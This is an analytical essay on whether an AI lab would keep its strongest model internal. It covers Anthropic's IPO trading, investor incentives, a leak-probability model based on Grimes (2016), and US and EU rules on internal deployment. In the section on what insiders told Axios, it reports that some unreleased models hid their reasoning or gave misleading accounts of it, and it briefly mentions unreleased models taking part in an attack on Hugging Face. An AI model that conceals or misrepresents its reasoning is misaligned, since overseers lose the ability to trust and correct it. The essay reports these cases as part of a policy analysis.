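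Investors accepted these terms. According to Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut*, orders for the shares exceeded $500bn, more than five times the $93.5bn that the offering raised, counting the extra shares the banks bought. Chip makers and cloud companies, including Nvidia, Broadcom, Google and Microsoft, bought the $26bn of shares in the private sale. They have an unusual reason to be patient, because Anthropic spends much of its money on their products. If a lab stopped selling to customers, a supplier might tolerate this for longer than other shareholders would, but only while the lab could still pay its bills.

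Shareholders can sell their shares, and if the price falls, it becomes more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and to pay staff in shares. Insiders also have reasons to care about the price. Anthropic let certain employees sell part of their holdings from the first day of trading and more after later earnings announcements, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, the company's president, each sold shares worth more than $280m to the banks.

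### How the shares traded

Anthropic first offered its shares at $70 to $78 and then raised the price to $83. Trading began on 19 November.

| Date in November 2026 | Price |
|---|---|
| 10: range on offer | $70 to $78 |
| Final offer price | $83.00 |
| 19: first trade | $111.50 |
| 19: close | $97.17 |
| 23: close | About $87.60 |
| 24: lowest price of the day | $75.61 |
| 24: close | $81.91 |

The last two prices come from Faridi (2026), *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*. By the close on 24 November, investors who bought at the offer price had lost 1.3%, and those who bought in the first trade had lost about 27%. News outlets reported valuations of $1tn and $1.5tn around that time, probably because the larger figure also counts shares that Anthropic has promised to staff and others but not yet issued. At $1.5tn, the company was worth about 40 times its sales over the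 previous 12 months.

The cause of the price fall wasn't immediately clear on the day, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026), and nobody has established it since. Technology shares had fallen widely the week before. They rallied on 23 November, when Nvidia brought back Jensen Huang as chief executive, but Anthropic's shares did not. Axios published its report on the staff's fears on 24 November, but Anthropic's shares were already below $83 before regular trading opened that day. One fund manager thought the offer price had been too high. The Straits Times also reports that Facebook fell below its offer price on its second day of trading in 2012 and that SpaceX took about a month to do so in 2026, so an early fall is a poor guide to later performance.

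The fall isn't evidence about withholding models, because Anthropic was selling its newest general model throughout. It had released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, the day before it published its price range.

### Would investors force a release?

The case that they would rests on growth. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that expected valuations of Anthropic fell from $2tn in mid-August to about $1.5tn in late October, as quarterly growth slowed from 145% to 45%. Technology shares were also falling, so slower growth explains only some of the drop. Mowshowitz notes that estimates of Anthropic's value on prediction markets fell by only about 4% after the third-quarter figures, though he thinks traders already expected weak results.

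Anthropic behaved as though investors cared about sales. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie*, it added to its amended prospectus of 10 November that its annualised revenue had reached about $81bn at the end of October, $10bn more than a month earlier. A lab that had just withdrawn its models from sale could not have reported such a figure.

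Supporters of secrecy can point to the same share price. Investors who pay 40 times sales for a firm with an operating loss are already paying for expected future profits, and they might pay more for a lab that could show them a decisive lead. This is a good argument, but most investors base their expectations on past sales growth, and they would have to rely instead on a claim about a model that few of them had seen.

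The size of the lead needed depends on what winning is worth. Suppose winning the race would be worth $10tn to the example lab's shareholders, and investors value the lab at a multiple of its sales. Withholding then pays only if it raises the chance of winning enough to offset the value of the lost sales.

| Plan | Sales given up | Extra chance of winning needed, at 10 times sales | At 40 times sales |
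|---|---|---|---|
| Full internal use | $40bn a year | 4 percentage points | 16 percentage points |
| Always hold back the best model | $8bn a year | 0.8 points | 3.2 points |
| Delay one model by six months | $4bn once | 0.04 points | 0.04 points |

The first row is too pessimistic for a lab that stops selling for only a year, since some customers would return. By the earlier estimate, that year would add 5.7 months to its lead. Investors who think those months would raise the chance of winning by several percentage points could reasonably support stopping sales, while those who think rivals would catch up anyway would not. Both groups could easily accept a six-month delay, because it costs so little that a tiny improvement in the odds would justify it.

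A private lab could put this case to a few backers and let them test the model. A listed lab would have to make it in public, and competitors would learn from the announcement that a much better model was possible. If it kept quiet, shareholders would see only the lost sales. Anthropic's founders have enough votes to withstand the resulting fall in the share price, but the company would have to raise any new money at the lower price.

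## What employees know and what the law requires firms to report

A lab that tells shareholders nothing about its best model still has to tell many of its own staff. Researchers train the model, engineers keep its chips running, testers look for dangerous behaviour and finance staff see what it costs. Some outsiders learn of it too, such as cloud suppliers, contract testers and any broker the lab trades through.

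The more a lab uses a model internally, the more employees know about it. Anthropic's technical report on Claude Opus 4.6, cited in Pistillo's *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2026), describes staff using several trial versions before the release, with more staff using them over time. Faster research depends on this kind of wide use, because a model speeds up only the researchers who can use it. A lab could hardly hide a model that its whole research team uses, but trading needs far fewer people, and a lab could hide the work of a 20-person trading desk from the rest of its staff.

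### Why people talk

Some researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues doubted that labs could keep their advantages secret, because staff change jobs, spies steal and rivals make the same discoveries. Interviewees also mentioned a culture of boasting and insiders who leak milestones. Job moves probably matter most for the spread of methods. California courts generally refuse to enforce contracts that stop staff from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law forbids researchers from taking files, but a new employer still benefits if they remember which experiments failed.

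Start-up founders have to persuade investors that they know something others don't. If a founder believes AI will soon do research by itself because of what she saw an unreleased model do, she has to explain that belief somehow, and a careful investor may guess where it came from.

Employees who own shares gain when outsiders learn of their firm's lead. If the news raises the share price by a tenth, an employee with $5m of shares gains $500,000. American law bars employees of a listed company from trading its shares on important unpublished information, so a listed lab with a big secret has to stop the people who know it from selling. This frustrates them and gives their colleagues a hint that the lab is keeping a secret.

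Conscience is another motive for disclosure. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 and warned in a public thread that AI could "kill us all in a decade". Pride prompts disclosure faster, in firms as much as in their staff. Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) reports that a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Celebrating such a result makes it hard for a firm to hide the model that helped produce it.

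Staff can also bet on what they know, on prediction markets or by trading the shares of companies that a new model would hurt. In Kyle's model of trading, half of an informed trader's knowledge ends up in the price, so the bets reveal part of the secret. A lab can forbid its staff to bet, but they could still bet through friends, whose accounts the lab can't see.

### A simple model of leaks

Suppose each person who knows a secret has the same small chance of giving it away in any year, whatever the others do. For *N* people, a yearly rate *p* and *t* years, the chance of at least one disclosure is

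1 − exp(−*Npt*).

If *N* people know a secret and each discloses it at an annual rate *p*, the expected number of disclosures over *t* years is *Npt*, and the chance of none is exp(−*Npt*). With 500 people and a rate of 0.1%, the expected number is 0.5 per year, and the chance of at least one disclosure in a year is 39%.

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used a version of this model to test whether a large conspiracy, such as a faked moon landing, could stay hidden. He estimated *p* from three real scandals by assuming that the chance of exposure had reached 50% by the time each came out, and working backwards from the number of people involved. The American government's PRISM surveillance programme lasted about six years before Edward Snowden exposed it. Grimes counted all 30,000 National Security Agency staff as insiders, which gives a *p* of about 4 in a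 million a year. The Tuskegee experiment, in which US health officials left men with syphilis untreated, gives almost the same rate. A scandal over unreliable FBI forensic tests, with 500 insiders and six years to exposure, gives about 245 in a million.

The table applies these rates, and two higher ones, to the 500 people at the example lab who know about its best model. The lab's lead lasts six months, and its cash would last 27 months without sales.

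| Yearly rate per person | Chance of a leak in six months | In one year | In 27 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 4 in a million (PRISM) | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| About 245 in a million (FBI) | 6% | 12% | 24% |
| 0.1% | 22% | 39% | 68% |
| 1% | 92% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Grimes's own equation replaces *Np* with 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, the chance that at least one of the *N* people leaks within a year. The two versions agree when leaks are rare. But Grimes's term can never exceed 1, so his equation caps the chance of exposure within a year at 63%, however many people know. For 500 people, it gives 33% at a rate of 0.1% and 63% at 1%. The simpler formula is better at the 1% rate, because when five disclosures are expected in a year, the chance of none is less than 1%.

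Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, fixed a different mistake. When the number of insiders changed, his original equation applied the latest number to the whole period. Suppose the group at the example lab grows steadily from 100 to 900 people over a year. The average is 500, so at 0.1% the chance of a leak is still 39%. Using 900 for the whole year would give 59%. The correction doesn't affect results for groups of constant size, including those in the table.

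### Which rate suits an AI firm

Grimes deliberately set the PRISM rate low. He wanted to show that big conspiracies would fail even on assumptions that favoured them, so he counted every employee of the agency as an insider. If only 300 people had known about the programme, the rate would be about 400 in a million. But a rate based on exposed scandals may be too high, because secrets that people kept never enter the data. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, a critique of Grimes's paper, points out how hard it is to know how many conspiracies succeed.

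AI staff probably talk more than the people in these scandals did. A researcher who leaks usually risks a lawsuit and their career, whereas Snowden faced prison. People involved in a scandal also have their own wrongdoing to hide, while someone who helped build the world's best model has good reason to want people to know. Reporters and rival labs also call AI researchers often.

Mills's article, which cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, provides a check on the rate. If half of them worked at the two firms, and the firms employ 10,000 people between them, then about 0.12% of employees talked for a single story. Reporters published many other stories based on insiders that year, so 0.1% looks like a low estimate and 1% is plausible. The check is rough because people talk more freely once they know that colleagues have talked, and these sources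 may have spoken only because they were worried about safety.

An employee's disclosure doesn't always make a secret public. Frederic Whitehurst, who revealed the FBI scandal, wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors before the public heard of it. Rumours about AI models are so common that outsiders may ignore a true one, and firms can deny them, as Anthropic's chief executive denied the claim about Claude 3.5 Opus.

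### What insiders told Axios

Mills's sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sold, and that many employees no longer believed the firms could release them safely. Researchers had found no reliable way to control the strongest models, and some models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it. So people at both firms were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all.

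These employees were discussing something like partly withholding models, but for safety rather than profit. Some favoured letting customers benefit from the models only through products for business, science and mathematics. Others feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety by releasing too much. Staff who thought private use was more profitable would have feared that the firms would release too little.

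Neither firm disputed that the models existed. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company was responsible for how it used models internally as well as for what it released, and mentioned the delay to a recent model's training. Business Today, summarising the article, adds that researchers also see risks in internal testing and use.

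The article is good evidence that labs can't hide much about their plans. Before either firm had announced a decision, two dozen people told a reporter about the debate over what to release, which is among the more sensitive discussions a firm can have.

It's weaker evidence that a lab couldn't hide a model, because the public already knew of some of these models, partly from the firms themselves. Anthropic had described Model 2 in August. Mills herself lists the Riemann proof, the hundreds of mathematical results from an unreleased OpenAI model, and the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face, in which unreleased models took part. The sources described what the models could do and why that worried them, which is much less useful to a competitor than knowing how the firms trained the models.

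### American laws that reach internal use

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), those with annual revenue above $500m must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1bn of damage, through help with weapons, unsupervised crimes or escape from the developer's control.

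Competitors would not see these reports. The law exempts them from public-records requests and, according to the text on Counsel Stack, requires officials to consider trade secrets before passing any report to another agency. Firms must also publish a report on each new model, but only when they make the model available to somebody else. A lab that kept its best model internal would have to publish its general safety policy but nothing about that model.

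New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, has similar rules. Large developers will send confidential summaries on internal use to the state's financial regulator and register with it every two years. They will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Fines start at $1m and rise to $3m for later violations, too small to matter much to the example lab.

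It is unclear whether the New York law would cover a lab that sells nothing. DWT, a law firm, describes the law as covering developers that make their models available in New York, which might exclude a lab with no customers. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the wider wording "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state. Under that wording, a few employees using the model in a New York office could be enough to bring the lab under the law, and a lab that traded on Wall Street would probably want such an office.

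Both laws have a revenue threshold, so if the example lab stopped selling for a whole year, it would not have to send the quarterly reports on internal use the next year unless its trading income counted as revenue. Its internal use would by then be greater than ever. A firm that had never sold anything would not have to send the reports either. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft federal law from Anthropic that avoids this problem by also covering firms that spend more than $1bn a year on AI research.

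### Who the law protects

SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to investigate. It protects reports of catastrophic risk only when they come from staff responsible for dealing with serious safety incidents, and nobody yet knows how broadly courts will read that phrase. It protects all employees who report that the firm has broken the law. Large firms must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

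LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds several weaknesses. Contractors have no protection, although labs often use them to test models for danger. The state's fine for punishing a whistleblower is at most $10,000, so the main deterrent is a lawsuit by the employee. SB 53 does not protect staff who talk to journalists, so it did not protect the employees who spoke to Mills.

These rules do little to expose a lab's business plans. SB 53 would not protect an employee who revealed that the lab was secretly trading shares, because lawful trading is neither a catastrophic risk nor a violation. It would be different if the lab traded on its customers' confidential data, because an employee who told the authorities would be reporting a crime.

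Congress may extend these protections. A bill that would cover former employees and contractors as well as current staff was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

### The dispute over the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act doesn't say directly whether it covers a model that a firm only uses itself, and Pistillo gives arguments for both readings. The Act applies to firms that put an AI system into service in the EU, and it defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system "for own use". The European Commission's guidelines also give use in a firm's internal processes as an example of placing a general-purpose model on the market.

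However, the Act exempts systems that a firm develops and uses only for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development before a system goes on sale or into service. A lab could argue that using a model to build the next one falls under these exemptions. Pistillo thinks the provisions are consistent if the Act covers internal use in general, excludes the development work before it, and exempts systems with a purely scientific purpose.

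Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, argue that speeding up the development of commercial models should not count as scientific research, because it is work on a product. This seems the better reading for a lab that plans to sell its next model, but it is less clear for a lab that never intends to sell anything. The research exemption wouldn't help a lab that used its model for trading, because trading has no scientific purpose.

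A lab with all its staff and computers in America could still argue that it doesn't use the model in the EU. Pistillo notes that nobody knows how courts will interpret that condition. The Act also applies when somebody uses a system's output in the EU, which might cover a lab that traded shares in Frankfurt or Paris.

### What regulators still can't see

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper compared the two state laws, the EU rules and a federal bill and found three gaps in how they treat internal use. One gap is unclear scope. Both state laws require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word, so a lab could call heavy use an experiment for months.

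Fixed reporting dates also work poorly for models that change constantly. Suppose a lab assesses a model in January, then spends February training it daily on new internal data and connecting it to more of the lab's systems. The model may be far more capable by March, but the lab itself decides whether any single change was big enough to report. Models sold to customers change less often, because customers want stable versions.

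The most serious gap is that regulators learn little about a private model unless the firm tells them, because it doesn't generate the complaints, reviews and independent tests that a product on sale does. The federal bill would let officials demand a developer's code and model parameters, but they would first have to know which developers to ask. Officials will be able to learn from New York's register which firms to watch, but not which models those firms have. Under the state laws, regulators receive summaries without the test data and have no independent way to check them. For internal systems, EU regulators mostly get a general description of the firm's safety procedures, plus reports of serious incidents.

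Some proposals before Congress would narrow these gaps. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* describes a bill that would give developers seven days to report evidence that a model can speed up the development of more powerful AI by itself. That would cover the main internal use that Stix and colleagues worry about. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require outside reviews of frontier developers but would also replace the state laws. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

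Congress can investigate without passing a law. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that incoming committee chairs have promised oversight of AI companies. A subpoena could force a lab's executives to describe their internal use of models under oath.

### Secrets that leak and secrets that keep

News that a strong model exists leaks easily. Hundreds of people know about the model, any of them can reveal it in a sentence, and outsiders can guess it from a surprising result or a huge order for chips. Methods are harder to leak because fewer people understand the whole of a training process or a trading strategy. A competitor who hears about a method also needs chips, data and skilled staff to use it.

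Suppose 100 people at the example lab know how it trained the model and 20 know how it trades. Under the leak model, the two secrets then have very different chances of leaking during the six-month lead.

| Secret | People who know | Chance of a leak at 0.1% a year | At 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strong model exists | 500 | 22% | 92% |
| How the lab trained it | 100 | 5% | 39% |
| How the lab trades with it | 20 | 1% | 10% |

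Trading profit depends mainly on the last of these. The lab would earn an estimated $3.75bn in six months if nobody copied its strategy. In the earlier trading calculation, two traders who have identical forecasts and trade a hundred times a day each earn about a tenth of what one would earn alone. If a leak let a rival copy the lab's forecasts at once, the lab's profit would therefore fall by about nine-tenths from that day. If 20 people knew the strategy and each had a 1% chance per year of leaking it, the lab would lose about $160m on average, or 4% of its profit. If 500 people knew, it would lose about $2.1bn on average. Real losses would be smaller, because a rival would also need a model as good as the lab's.

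Hiding the model's existence helps a trading lab only a little, since market makers would notice their losses soon enough without any leak.

A research lead depends mostly on methods. Competitors who learn only that a much better model is possible might work harder and catch up a month sooner. Customers would pay $8bn a year for the newest model, so that month would cost the example lab about $670m. If competitors also learned how the lab had trained the model, they might eliminate all 3.6 months of lead that a speed-up of 1.3 adds in a year, which would cost the lab $2.4bn.

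Mollick's prediction that a lab would keep a superhuman model quiet is therefore doubtful, at least beyond a few months, but the lab could lose that secret and still make most of the money. The greater danger from a leak is political. If the public learned that a lab was secretly trading with a superhuman model, Congress could summon its executives and regulators could examine its trades, and either might end the operation before a competitor worked out how it made money.
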